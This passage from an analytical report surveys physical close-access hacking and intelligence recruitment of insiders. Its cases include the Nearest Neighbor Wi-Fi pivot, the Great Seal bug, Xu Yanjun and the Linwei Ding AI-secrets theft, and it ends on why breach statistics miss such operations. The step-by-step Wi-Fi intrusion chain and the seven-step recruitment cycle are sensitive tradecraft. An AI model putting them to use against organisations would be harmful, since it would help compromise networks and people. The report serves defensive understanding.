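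American services have used comparable methods. Leaked NSA documents describe BLINDDATE, software for breaking into Wi-Fi that ran on a mobile antenna system and could also be attached to a drone. One component redirected a target's wireless traffic to an NSA server, which could then infect the target's computer. The Special Collection Service usually carries out this kind of operation from inside US diplomatic buildings. It pairs CIA officers, who arrange physical or human access, with NSA interception specialists. The GRU team in The Hague was similar, with two hackers and two officers for human intelligence support. A team inside an embassy does not need to hire a car, and the local police cannot search the building, but the embassy is only useful against targets within range.

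### The Nearest Neighbor attack

In early 2022, shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers broke into the office Wi-Fi of an organisation in Washington, D.C. from thousands of miles away. The security company Volexity investigated that year and published its findings in November 2024. It attributed the intrusion to a Russian group that others call APT28 or Fancy Bear, which Western governments identify with Unit 26165. Volexity did not name the victim, which it called Organization A, but concluded that the hackers wanted data about projects on Ukraine. TechTarget's *Volexity details Russia's novel 'Nearest Neighbor Attack'* (2024) gives the steps:

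1. The hackers guessed passwords for the organisation's online services by password spraying, which means trying a few likely passwords on many accounts. They found valid ones for three employees.
2. Those services also required multifactor authentication, a second proof of identity such as a code on a phone. The passwords alone were useless there.
3. The office Wi-Fi accepted the same passwords without a second proof, but the hackers were far out of range.
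4. They therefore hacked other organisations in buildings nearby. One of these had a virtual private network, a service for connecting from outside, that did not require multifactor authentication either.
5. Inside a neighbour's network, they looked for a computer that had a wired connection and also a Wi-Fi adapter.
6. They controlled that computer over the wired network and used its Wi-Fi adapter to join Organization A's wireless network with a stolen password.

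From there they moved through the network with ordinary Windows tools, which attract less attention than malicious software, and copied data out. SecurityWeek's *Russian Cyberspies Hacked Building Across Street From Target for Wi-Fi Attack* reported that Volexity also found a third organisation in the chain, from which the hackers had connected to both of the others over Wi-Fi.

The method works because a Wi-Fi network usually admits any computer within range that presents a valid password, whoever is controlling it. The hackers had no equipment of their own in Washington, so they used the radio in a neighbour's device. This counts as a close-access operation under the definition used here because it depended on a device near the target, although every action the hackers took was remote. Volexity pointed out that they had the benefits of being close without the risk of being identified or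 detained.

The hackers did not have to travel, but they had to break into several organisations to reach one, and each extra intrusion could have alerted somebody. They also had to be lucky enough to find a badly protected neighbour with a suitable computer within radio range. An office in a crowded city centre is much more exposed to this kind of attack than a building on its own land. Organization A could have stopped them by requiring a second proof of identity on its Wi-Fi.

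Discovery did not stop the hackers for long. They were quiet for a month after Volexity first found them, then came back through the guest Wi-Fi. The organisation believed that this network was separate from the wired one, but one computer could reach both, and the password of one of the stolen accounts had not been reset. The MIVD ended the operation in The Hague by expelling four people, but the defenders in Washington had nobody to remove and had to find and close every route.

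The hackers were also hard to identify. Their ordinary tools left few distinctive traces, and they deleted files. Volexity became confident who they were only after Microsoft published a report in April 2024 on a tool that it said was unique to the group. The report listed file names and locations that Volexity had seen in Washington. Hacking through a neighbour was apparently new to most specialists. One commentator in a newsletter from SANS, a security training organisation, had heard people speculate about such attacks but had never seen one documented. The closest case he knew of involved an attacker who landed a drone on a financial institution's building and used it as a Wi-Fi relay.

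How long the group continued is uncertain. MITRE's *APT28 Nearest Neighbor Campaign* (2025), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attacker techniques, dates the campaign from February 2022 to November 2024. Volexity published its report in November 2024, so the intrusions may have ended earlier.

### Hired amateurs and hacked cameras

A service can also pay someone who lives near the target. In September 2025 Dutch police arrested two 17-year-old boys on suspicion of spying. DutchNews' *Two Dutch teens arrested for spying, possibly for Russia* (2025) reported that, according to one boy's father, a pro-Russian hacker had recruited his son on Telegram. In August the boy had allegedly carried a Wi-Fi sniffer, a device that can map wireless networks and intercept data, past the offices of Europol (the EU's police agency) and Eurojust (its agency for cooperation between prosecutors) and past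 the Canadian embassy in The Hague.

The arrests followed a tip from the Dutch domestic intelligence service, the AIVD, according to The Moscow Times' *Netherlands Detains 2 Teens on Suspicion of Spying for Pro-Russia Hackers* (2025). A judge kept one boy in custody and released the other on bail. A spokesperson for the prosecutors said the case concerned government-sponsored interference, according to Paganini's *Dutch teens arrested for spying on behalf of pro-Russian hackers* (2025). When Infosecurity Magazine asked, prosecutors declined to confirm any Russian link (*Dutch Authorities Arrest Teens in Foreign Interference Case*), but Dick Schoof, the Dutch prime minister at the time, called the case part of Russia's hybrid attacks on Europe. The details of the recruitment come mainly from a suspect's father, who has an obvious interest in how the public sees his son, and the boys were still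 only suspects in March 2026.

If the allegations are true, the boys did a small, simple part of a larger job. Uren doubts teenagers could replace trained GRU hackers, but thinks they are cheaper, less risky for the service and good enough for some tasks. A map of the wireless networks around a building would help hackers repeat the Nearest Neighbor attack, because it would show which neighbours were in range. Russian services have hired local people across Europe for sabotage, surveillance and graffiti since at least 2022, but Uren considers the use of such recruits in cyber espionage new. He expects it is happening in other countries too.

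Hired amateurs move the risk of arrest from the service to the person it hires. Experts told the Dutch press that the two boys faced up to eight years in prison, while the men who came from Moscow in 2018 were home the same day or soon after. Whoever gave the instructions on Telegram stayed out of reach. The arrangement also makes a conviction harder. Under the new Dutch espionage law, prosecutors must prove that a suspect knowingly acted for a foreign state, according to ParlamentníListy.cz's *„Čistka proti špatnému myšlení.“ Politolog varuje* (2026), a Czech article relaying a Politico report. They might not be able to prove that about a boy who thought he was helping a hacker he'd met online. In the same report, a senior Dutch intelligence official said that citizens were now offering to do such tasks for money, adventure or other reasons.

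Amateurs are unreliable. They haven't learned to notice surveillance, they may talk, and their instructions may be on their phones. The intelligence service can accept this because it loses little when one is caught, and an amateur who knows only a name on Telegram can't reveal much.

Some operations do not need even a hired walker. In July 2026 the Dutch intelligence agencies reported that Russian hackers had compromised internet-connected cameras, including a small number along military routes in the Netherlands. NL Times' *Dutch spy agencies* (2026) described how Russia used them to watch military transport and equipment bound for Ukraine. A generation ago this would have required an observer at the roadside. As in Washington, the hackers used a device that someone else had installed in the right place, although a camera does not by itself give access to a network.

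### Getting a device into the building

Wi-Fi signals reach beyond a building's walls, but conversations in a closed room and data on a computer with no wireless connection usually don't. To get at these, an attacker has to bring something inside. In three well-known cases, the attackers persuaded the occupants to accept a gift, came in as builders, or had a guard open the door.

In August 1945, Soviet schoolchildren gave the American ambassador in Moscow, Averell Harriman, a carved wooden copy of the Great Seal of the United States. It contained a listening device designed by Leon Theremin and hung in the ambassador's residence until 1952. The device had no battery or active electronics, only a small metal chamber with a thin membrane and an antenna. Soviet operators nearby aimed a radio beam at it. Voices in the room made the membrane vibrate, which changed the signal the antenna sent back,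 and the operators could recover the speech from those changes.

When the beam was off, the bug emitted no signal for a search team to detect, and it had no battery to run down. American technicians found it in 1952 while the ambassador, George Kennan, dictated aloud to tempt the Soviet operators into switching on the beam. Operators had to stay close to the residence while the bug was in use, which was easy in Moscow but would have been dangerous abroad. The United States kept the discovery quiet until 1960, which spared both countries a public dispute, and then displayed the carving at the United Nations to answer Soviet complaints about American spy flights.

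In 2004, Australia was negotiating with East Timor, one of the poorest countries in Asia, over oil and gas under the sea between them. According to a former Australian Secret Intelligence Service officer known publicly as Witness K, the service bugged East Timor's cabinet room that year by hiding listening devices in the walls of government offices in Dili while an Australian aid programme was renovating them. An aid project gives strangers with tools a reason to be inside, and the host welcomes the work. Australia's negotiators could have used the devices to learn what the other side would accept, information worth far more than the renovation cost.

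Australia has neither confirmed nor denied the operation, so the evidence is mainly Witness K's account, though the government's reaction lends it some support. In 2013 Australia's domestic security service raided the home of Witness K and the office of his lawyer, Bernard Collaery, and prosecutors later charged both with revealing secret information. Witness K received a suspended sentence in 2021, and the government dropped the case against Collaery in 2022. East Timor used the allegation to challenge the treaty that came out of the negotiations, and the two countries signed a new one in 2018. The operation came to light because a participant objected to it, not through a search of the cabinet room, so better equipment would not have kept it secret.

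Criminals have also got into buildings. In 2004 a gang tried to steal about £229 million from the London offices of the Japanese bank Sumitomo Mitsui. A security supervisor let two Belgian hackers in at night, and they set up keyloggers, which record everything typed, on staff computers. Early press accounts described small devices plugged into the machines, while the later trial dealt with software, but both methods needed someone at the keyboard. The gang collected employees' usernames and passwords, returned a few weeks later and tried to send the money to accounts abroad.

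The transfers failed because the hackers filled in part of the payment form incorrectly, and a London court convicted members of the gang in 2009. The gang had got past the bank's guards, locks and passwords with commercially available tools and no help from any state. An intelligence service would probably have wanted the bank's information, which it could have kept reading for as long as the passwords worked, so it would have had less need to return. A thief, by contrast, has to move the money, which the victim notices. The gang's main advantage was the supervisor, who already worked there and had the authority to let people in.

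## How intelligence services recruit people inside a target or place them there

The security supervisor who let hackers into Sumitomo Mitsui at night was helping criminals, but intelligence services also want people in his position, because someone with a badge and a password can get past defences that would stop a team in a parked car. An intelligence officer is an employee of the service. The person the officer recruits, called a source or agent, usually keeps an ordinary job and takes most of the risk.

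### The recruitment cycle

In 2021 James Olson, a former chief of counterintelligence at the CIA, described recruitment to a jury in Cincinnati. He said that all intelligence services recruit spies through the same step-by-step process. Services divide it up differently, but a common version has seven steps:

1. Spotting: the officer looks for people who have access to what he wants.
2. Assessing: he learns what a candidate knows, wants and fears, and whether the candidate can keep a secret.
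3. Approaching: he makes contact, often under a false name and for a harmless reason.
4. Recruiting: he asks for secret cooperation, or lets small favours grow until it becomes awkward to refuse.
5. Tasking: he tells the source what to get.
6. Paying: he rewards the source, which also makes it harder for the source to go to the police.
7. Protecting: he arranges meetings, messages and cover stories so that nobody notices.

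The order of recruitment steps can vary. Officers often pay people before asking for anything secret, because someone who has already accepted money for an innocent talk will find the next request harder to refuse.

### Xu Yanjun and GE Aviation

Olson was testifying for the prosecution against Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, which runs the country's foreign intelligence. The FBI won over Xu's source partway through the operation, so the court record covers almost every step. The Sixth Circuit appeals court summarised the evidence in *United States v. Xu* (2024).

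Xu joined the ministry in 2003 and rose to deputy division director in Jiangsu province, responsible for obtaining foreign aviation technology. From 2013 he and his colleagues invited experts from foreign companies to give talks in China, and paid for their travel and time. Chinese aviation experts met Xu before each visit to go over the technology he wanted. They talked to the guest during the visit, and afterwards judged what the information was worth and what to ask next, so Xu didn't have to understand jet engines himself. He generally chose people with connections to China, from companies including Honeywell, Boeing and the French engine maker Safran.

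In March 2017 a man calling himself Chen Feng used LinkedIn to contact David Zheng, a GE Aviation engineer who specialised in composite fan blades. Chen said he ran the international exchange office at an aeronautics university in Nanjing, and invited Zheng to speak there. Zheng, who was already planning to visit family in China, accepted but warned that he couldn't share GE's proprietary information. He didn't tell GE about the invitation, and before leaving he copied five export-controlled GE training files to his own computer without permission. An intelligence officer would see promise in an engineer who accepts a paid trip and hides it from his employer.

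In China, Chen introduced Zheng to Xu, who posed as "Qu Hui" of a provincial science association. After the talk, Chen gave Zheng $3,500 for travel and the presentation, and Zheng understood that the money came from Xu. Xu told Zheng he was welcome to come back and speak again. Nobody had yet asked Zheng to become a spy, and to an observer the trip would have looked like a family visit and a university lecture.

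The FBI began investigating the trip, for reasons the court didn't explain. Agents interviewed Zheng in November 2017, and he agreed to cooperate in return for not being prosecuted. From then on, the FBI controlled Xu's source.

Xu then became more demanding. He asked Zheng for a directory of every file on his computer and told him how to make one. Then he asked Zheng to copy files to a portable drive and bring his work computer to Europe, where Zheng said GE was sending him. Xu had also emailed a list of technical topics, which Olson thought was consistent with the requirements that intelligence services get from technical experts. Xu warned Zheng not to use his GE email for sensitive material, and suggested meeting in a coffee shop where colleagues wouldn't see them.

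In April 2018 Belgian police arrested Xu and a colleague at the FBI's request. Xu was carrying blank memory cards, an empty hard drive and $7,000 in envelopes. Police also found photographs of Zheng's family and handwritten questions about GE's fan blades. The two men had four phones, and someone remotely wiped one of them soon after the arrest.

A jury convicted Xu in November 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years. On appeal his lawyers argued that Olson had improperly told the jury what Xu intended. The appeals court disagreed and noted that the trial judge had told jurors to ignore any such testimony. It repeated its conclusion in an amended opinion in August 2024, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2024). That November, the United States sent Xu home in a prisoner exchange.

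Recruitment can be very cheap compared with what it might yield. The trial judge estimated the intended loss to GE at about $50 million, assuming only that a Chinese competitor would take 1 per cent of its commercial engine business for one year. The recorded payments and the cash in Xu's envelopes come to $10,500. That total excludes the salaries of Xu and his colleagues and the cost of the many invitations that presumably produced nothing.

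Xu's bureau also combined recruitment with hacking. In a separate 2018 case, US prosecutors alleged that Jiangsu intelligence officers had used two employees at Safran's Suzhou office to help get malware into the company's network.

The approach on LinkedIn also took little effort. People list their employers, skills and past jobs there, so an officer can do most of the work of finding potential recruits from a desk. In October 2023 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said that Chinese spies had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. In November 2025 MI5 warned members of Parliament about two supposed headhunters on LinkedIn who, it said, were working for Chinese intelligence. McCallum's figure counts approaches, so it gives little indication of how many people agreed to anything.

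### Why people agree

Money is the most obvious reason to spy. In 2014 and 2015 Saudi officials cultivated two employees of Twitter. Ahmad Abouammo, who managed media partnerships in the Middle East, received $200,000 through a relative's bank account in Lebanon and a luxury watch that he later offered for sale at $42,000. Prosecutors said that Ali Alzabarah, an engineer, looked up data on more than 6,000 accounts in 2015, including those of critics of the Saudi government. His job was to keep the site running, but he had access to far more than that required. He flew to Saudi Arabia the day after managers confronted him, and has never stood trial. A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022 of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, and he was sentenced to three and a half years in prison.

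Ana Montes, the leading Cuba analyst at the US military's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), spied for Cuba because she thought American policy towards the island was cruel. She accepted little more than expenses. She memorised documents at work and typed them up at home, so bag searches and software that watches for copied files would have found nothing. She passed the documents on using encrypted disks and received her instructions as coded numbers over short-wave radio. She also passed a lie detector test in 1994.

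Intelligence services have also gained agents through coercion, grievance and romance. John Vassall, a clerk at the British embassy in Moscow, spied for the Soviet Union from the mid-1950s after its officers photographed him having sex with men, which was then a crime in both countries. Edward Lee Howard gave the KGB secrets about the CIA's Moscow operations after the CIA dismissed him in 1983. Gabriele Gast, a West German student, fell in love in 1968 with a man who turned out to work for the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry. She later worked for the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, and passed its reports to East Germany.

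A person can have more than one of these motives. Abouammo presumably liked the attention of powerful people as well as the money, and Gast came to believe in what she was doing. Checking for debt, the traditional warning sign, wouldn't have exposed Montes.

Concentrating on foreigners would also have missed most American spies. Katherine Herbig, a researcher working for the US Defense Department, examined the records of 173 people in *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008). According to Secrecy News, a newsletter on government secrecy, she identified divided loyalties as a motive in recent cases. Even so, 65 per cent of the spies were born in the United States.

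### Placing someone in a job

A service can also recruit someone first and then get them hired, as with Gast and Montes. A fellow student introduced Montes to Cuban intelligence in 1984, when she had a minor job at the Justice Department, and she joined the DIA the following year. Neither woman had to do anything suspicious to get in, because both were well qualified and almost everything their employers' background checks covered was genuine.

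Xu also worked with a student, Ji Chaoqun, whom Jiangsu officers recruited before he left China to study engineering in Chicago. The Diplomat's *Uncovering Chinese Espionage in the US* (2018) cites the FBI's allegation that a senior officer in the province gave Ji his tasks. In 2016 Ji enlisted in the US Army Reserve through a programme for foreigners with useful skills, and denied on a security form having had any contact with a foreign government. He passed on biographical details of several people who might be worth recruiting, but the FBI arrested him before he reached the kind of post his handlers seem to have wanted for him. A jury convicted him in 2022. A service that places someone this way may wait years for a source who never gets access.

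Intelligence services sometimes have their own officers apply for positions inside a target. In 2022 a man with a Brazilian passport arrived in the Netherlands for an internship at the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The Dutch intelligence service AIVD identified him as Sergey Cherkasov, a GRU officer, and had him sent back to Brazil. He had spent about a decade building the false identity, which included a master's degree from an American university, and the GRU could no longer use it once he was exposed.

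North Korea places people in far larger numbers by having them apply for remote jobs. Its IT workers use stolen or invented identities, and helpers in the United States keep the employers' laptops running in their homes so that the workers appear to be in the country. In June 2025 US prosecutors described schemes in which workers had got jobs at more than 100 American companies. In one scheme, a worker accessed files containing export-controlled technical data at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

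Most of these workers seem to be earning money for the regime, so their numbers are a poor guide to how often intelligence services place spies. But their success in getting hired shows that many companies can't reliably establish who an applicant is, even when thousands of applicants use the same trick. A service that prepared one good candidate with a real degree and a real name would have a much easier time getting them hired.

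### Pressure on a whole organisation

RAND's 2024 list of human intelligence routes to model weights includes "organizational leverage attacks" and "organizationally approved access", neither of which depends on corrupting an individual employee. A government can make a licence or a large contract depend on technical cooperation. An investor under its influence can ask for detailed briefings, a seat on the board or places for visiting engineers. The employees who then hand over information are following their managers' instructions, so a programme that looks for disloyal staff would not detect them.

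State-backed recruitment can be difficult to tell from ordinary business. In 2016 Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese chipmaker with state backing, paid the Taiwanese company UMC to develop memory chips. UMC hired engineers from the Taiwanese arm of Micron, an American rival, and some of them brought Micron's files with them. UMC pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in 2020 and agreed to a $60 million fine. But in 2024 an American judge acquitted Jinhua because prosecutors hadn't proved that it conspired in the theft.

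### The agent in the Stuxnet operation

The control systems at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz had no connection to the internet, so attackers couldn't reach them from outside. An agent reportedly got Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged the plant's centrifuges, into the network. Most specialists attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel.

In 2019 the journalists Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported for Yahoo News that the AIVD had recruited an Iranian engineer at the request of the CIA and Israel's Mossad. He posed as a mechanic for a front company and visited Natanz several times in 2007. First he gathered details of the equipment, which the developers needed to target their code. Later he got Stuxnet into the plant on a USB stick, either by inserting the stick himself or by infecting the equipment of an engineer who unknowingly carried the code in.

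In 2024 Modderkolk gave a different account in the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant. He named the agent as Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer who had worked in the region and died in a motorcycle accident in Dubai in 2009. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources and differ on the agent's nationality, so the details are doubtful. Given how the plant was built, somebody almost certainly carried the code in, knowingly or not.

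Without a person on site, the attackers had less control. Later versions of Stuxnet first infected Iranian contractors, then spread by themselves. They reached computers beyond the intended targets, and a security company found the code in 2010.

### Linwei Ding and Google

The best-known AI theft case so far involved an insider, and the court found no proof that he had acted for a state. Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on its supercomputing data centres. From May 2022 he copied text from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. According to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*, prosecutors put the total at 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, within a year.

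The trade secrets covered Google's own AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work together, and a custom network card, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. They did not include model weights. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then founded his own, Zhisuan. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. During one of his trips to China, an intern used his Google badge so that he would appear to be in the office, according to prosecutors cited in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

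None of this was sophisticated, but it worked for about 19 months. According to the original indictment, Google learned at the end of December 2023, after Ding had resigned, that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It then searched its records and found the earlier uploads.

Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 and expanded the case in February 2025 to seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In American law, economic espionage means stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Ding argued that no government had sponsored him. Judge Vince Chhabria replied that the law did not require sponsorship, Courthouse News reported. A conviction for economic espionage therefore doesn't establish that a foreign state directed the theft.

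In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts. An FBI official said he had stolen the technology "on behalf of China's government", but the evidence supported a weaker claim. Ding had applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai in late 2023, and wrote that he wanted to help China reach an international standard in computing power. Prosecutors also showed that he hoped to work with two state-controlled entities on a supercomputer and chips.

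In August Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions because Ding had finished uploading by spring 2023, while the evidence of plans involving the Chinese state dated from that autumn. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria saw no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China had government ties, or that Ding meant to give secrets to an official. By late 2023, the judge wrote, Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

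The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, calling the theft a "systematic, brazen effort". The Justice Department is appealing against the acquittal, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing against his conviction.

In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus and three related companies. The department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money. MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets.

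Nobody in the trial evidence handled Ding as Xu handled Zheng. Ding seems to have chosen the documents himself and then looked for people to pay him. Mattis (2016), in *Chinese Human Intelligence Operations against the United States*, told a congressional commission that observers often confuse China's professional intelligence services with amateurs who collect technology. Government talent programmes blur the distinction, because they reward people like Ding without an officer recruiting them. Google would have lost the same documents either way, but an amateur leaves more clues. An officer would probably have told Ding not to advertise Google's technology to investors.

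Commercial rivals can also use insiders without state backing. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three engineers over secrets from TSMC, the world's leading chip manufacturer. One of the three had left TSMC for the Japanese supplier Tokyo Electron, and prosecutors alleged that he asked former colleagues for the information to help his new employer win orders.

### How long spies last and how they are caught

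The US Defense Department set up a research centre on personnel security in 1986 because of John Walker, a Navy communications specialist who sold codes to the Soviet Union. In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (2017), Herbig describes the outrage when people learned that Walker had been spying for 20 years. He was one of 11 Americans arrested for espionage in 1985, a record at the time. The table compares his case with others described above.

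| Source | Employer | Main lever | Time before discovery | What exposed the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Walker | US Navy | Money | Nearly 20 years | His former wife told the FBI |
| Gabriele Gast | BND | Romance | 17 years in the job | A former Stasi officer |
| Ana Montes | DIA | Ideology | About 16 years | Intelligence about an unnamed Cuban agent, and a colleague's suspicion |
| John Vassall | British government | Coercion | About 7 years | Soviet defectors |
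| Ali Alzabarah | Twitter | Money | Under a year | Reportedly a warning from Western intelligence officials |
| David Zheng | GE Aviation | Money | About 6 months | An FBI investigation of his trip |

Monitoring of the employer's computers does not appear to have produced the first lead in any of these cases. People gave the spies away, often people on the other side. This was also true of Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow on and off for more than 20 years. The United States identified him in 2000 by paying a Russian about $7 million for the KGB's file on its anonymous source. A company can't buy a file like that, so it depends on its government, or on colleagues who speak up, to find a professional spy.

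Reporting suspicions about a colleague doesn't always help. A colleague reported his suspicions about Montes in 1996, and a DIA investigator interviewed her but found too little to continue. The investigator returned to the case in 2000, when he heard that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent whose description fitted her. The FBI arrested her in September 2001.

The two company cases were short, which might mean that companies find spies faster or that intelligence officers want less from them, but two cases are too few to tell. The other cases are famous partly because they lasted so long, and many less famous spies have been caught on their first attempt to sell something.

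But the records also leave out long careers that haven't ended. A list of known American spies made in 1992 would have missed Montes, Hanssen and Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had been selling the names of its Soviet sources since 1985. All three were already active and turned out to be among the most damaging spies in American history. The average length of known cases therefore probably understates how long a good source lasts.

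Defense Department researchers have relied largely on open sources. Herbig and Martin Wiskoff, whose 2002 study covered 150 cases since 1947, wrote that classified government records held more, the History News Network reported. Herbig's 2008 study of 173 individuals presumably had the same gap.

The best public count of human and cyber methods comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. Its updated survey lists 224 reported instances of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000, excluding smuggling cases and more than 1,200 lawsuits over intellectual property. About 46 per cent of the instances involved cyber espionage, and the rest relied mostly on people. An earlier edition, *Survey of Chinese-linked Espionage in the United States Since 2000* (2022), covered 152 instances. Where CSIS could identify who was responsible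 and why, 45 per cent were Chinese military or government employees and 30 per cent were private citizens.

According to the Eastern Europe Studies Centre, a Lithuanian institute, 69 per cent of the 224 instances in the CSIS count date from after 2012. Some of the rise may reflect more prosecutions, since the Justice Department ran a programme on Chinese espionage from 2018 to 2022. The count also treats a hacking campaign with many victims and the recruitment of one engineer as one instance each, so it doesn't show which method does more harm. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (Tromblay, 2025), a study for a Washington technology policy institute, calls insiders the most damaging route for Chinese economic espionage. That is a judgement about the value of what insiders take, and the CSIS figures neither confirm nor contradict it.

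## Why these operations seldom appear in breach statistics

More than half of the Chinese espionage cases in the CSIS survey relied mostly on people. In Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), by contrast, insiders account for only 6 per cent of the intrusions whose starting point investigators could identify, and most of those insiders were North Korean IT workers. CSIS collected reported cases of espionage, many of which had ended in court. Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, investigates break-ins for customers who already know or suspect that something is wrong. Both figures can be accurate because each covers only the cases that reached the people who compiled it.

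### Four filters

An operation becomes a record in a breach collection only if four things happen:

1. Detection: somebody notices that something happened.
2. Recognition: somebody works out that it was a close-access operation, an interdiction or a recruitment, and not an ordinary hack or theft.
3. Disclosure: somebody who knows this tells the people who compile the collection.
4. Coding: the compilers file the case in a category that lets a reader see what it was.

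The expected number of records is the number of operations multiplied by the probability of passing each filter:

records = operations × P(detection) × P(recognition) × P(disclosure) × P(coding)

Each probability applies only to operations that passed the earlier filters. The product of the four is the recording probability, the chance that an operation that took place is counted.

Nobody knows the real values, so these numbers are invented. Suppose states carry out 100 such operations. Victims or investigators detect 30 and recognise half of those, which leaves 15. Somebody discloses 30 per cent of the 15, or four to five. The compilers code half of these in a way that makes them visible in the data, which leaves about 2 records. The probability that an operation is recorded this way is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5, a little over 2 per cent.

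Now suppose that criminals carry out 100 ransomware attacks, locking victims' files and demanding money. Victims can hardly miss these attacks, so the invented probabilities might be 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, which leaves about 36 records. A reader of the statistics would think ransomware was 16 times as common as the state operations, although there were 100 of each.

The result depends heavily on the guesses, because errors multiply. If each of the four probabilities for the state operations were 50% higher, 11 records would remain instead of 2. The filters also affect one another. A counterintelligence service is good at recognising a recruited engineer but has reasons to keep the case secret. A security company is more willing to publish but may mistake the case for an ordinary theft.

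### Whose cases get counted

The best-known annual collection of breach data is Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026). It covers more than 31,000 incidents in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025. More than 22,000 of them were breaches, which Verizon defines as incidents with a confirmed disclosure of data to someone unauthorised. Almost a hundred organisations supplied the data, including incident response firms, insurers and police forces.

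State-affiliated attackers appear in close to 15 per cent (about 2,400) of the breaches in which Verizon could say what kind of outsider was responsible. *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), a summary by the Russian security company Positive Technologies, puts the share of breaches with an espionage motive at 13 per cent. Most of the breaches are technical, with hacking in 64 per cent and malicious software in 63 per cent (many involve both).

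Physical theft and insider misuse account for far fewer breaches. The Verizon pattern closest to physical theft, Lost and Stolen Assets, has 88 breaches, or 0.4 per cent of the total, and employees lost the devices about four times as often as thieves took them. Insiders deliberately misused their access in 766 breaches, roughly 3 per cent. Espionage was the motive in 4 per cent of these, so the dataset contains at most a few dozen cases of insider spying for the year.

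Mandiant's figures on how intrusions began come from more than 500,000 hours of its own investigations in 2025. They have no category for close-access operations or intercepted equipment. The largest category is the exploitation of software flaws, at 32 per cent. Voice phishing, in which the attacker talks somebody into giving access, accounts for 11 per cent. The rest are access that another intruder had already gained (10), stolen credentials (9), compromised websites (8), email phishing (6), insiders (6), compromised suppliers (5) and "other" (13). Mandiant's examples of further starting points, such as guessing passwords by brute force, are all forms of remote access.

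Verizon puts its maximum margin of error for breaches at 0.9 percentage points, but this covers only random variation in the sample, not operations that none of the hundred contributors saw.

### What defenders are able to detect

In 14 per cent of Mandiant's 2025 cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from the criminals themselves, typically through a ransom note. Victims found 52 per cent on their own, and outsiders such as police or security companies reported the remaining 34 per cent.

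Spies do not send ransom notes, and they usually go undetected for longer. The median time between an intruder's arrival and discovery was 14 days across all of Mandiant's cases, but 122 days for both espionage and the North Korean IT workers, several of whom stayed for more than a year. These medians cover only intrusions that somebody eventually found, so they exclude intruders who are still inside.

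Defenders have become much better at noticing remote intrusions. In 2011 the median intrusion in Mandiant's cases went undetected for 416 days, and 94 per cent of victims learned of the breach from outsiders. Most of the improvement since then presumably came from watching computers more closely, which helps less against the methods described in the previous sections. The bug in the Great Seal gave off no signal when the Soviet beam was off. Ana Montes memorised documents instead of carrying them out. Someone who joins an office Wi-Fi network with a correct password looks like an employee.

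Insiders are similarly hard to detect because they use access that their employer gave them. Verizon recommends reviewing the recent activity of people who resign after handling sensitive data, a check that has caught numerous breaches in its collection. This works against an employee who gathers files on the way to a new job. But an intelligence service would usually want its source to stay, so a check at resignation would come years too late.

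### When investigators see an ordinary hack

Investigators may find an intrusion without learning how it began, and Mandiant's percentages leave out these cases. Some of the known starting points are also less certain than they look. Mandiant's category for stolen credentials typically includes cases where the first sign of trouble is an attacker logging in with a valid password. If an officer captures a password over hotel Wi-Fi, that login may be the only trace in the employer's records. This happened to the Canadian Centre for Ethics in Sport in 2016, when hackers entered its network with a password that the travelling GRU team had helped to steal in Lausanne.

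Attackers used stolen credentials in 36 per cent of the breaches in Verizon's data, or around 7,000 cases. In its discussion of attacks on web applications, Verizon says that the origin of the credentials is often unknown and suggests phishing, password-stealing software and earlier breaches. These probably explain nearly all of the cases. But if one in a thousand of the 7,000 had begun with a close-access team working from a hotel, the data would include seven such operations recorded as stolen-credential breaches.

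Compilers also have good reason to distrust unusual findings. Verizon's team writes that "when we hear hooves, we think horses, not zebras", because a unique result is more likely to come from a problem in data collection than from a real event. This is sensible with more than 22,000 breaches to sort, most of them ordinary, but it means compilers need unusually good evidence to accept a strange report, and small companies may not be able to supply it.

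An employer that catches an insider stealing files may not recognise that a foreign intelligence service is involved. An engineer who copies files for an intelligence officer does the same things on the company's computers as one who copies them for a competitor. The two differ in their private messages, foreign bank accounts and meetings abroad, which an employer generally has no right to examine. Without help from the authorities, a company often cannot tell which it has caught.

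### Why the people who know stay silent

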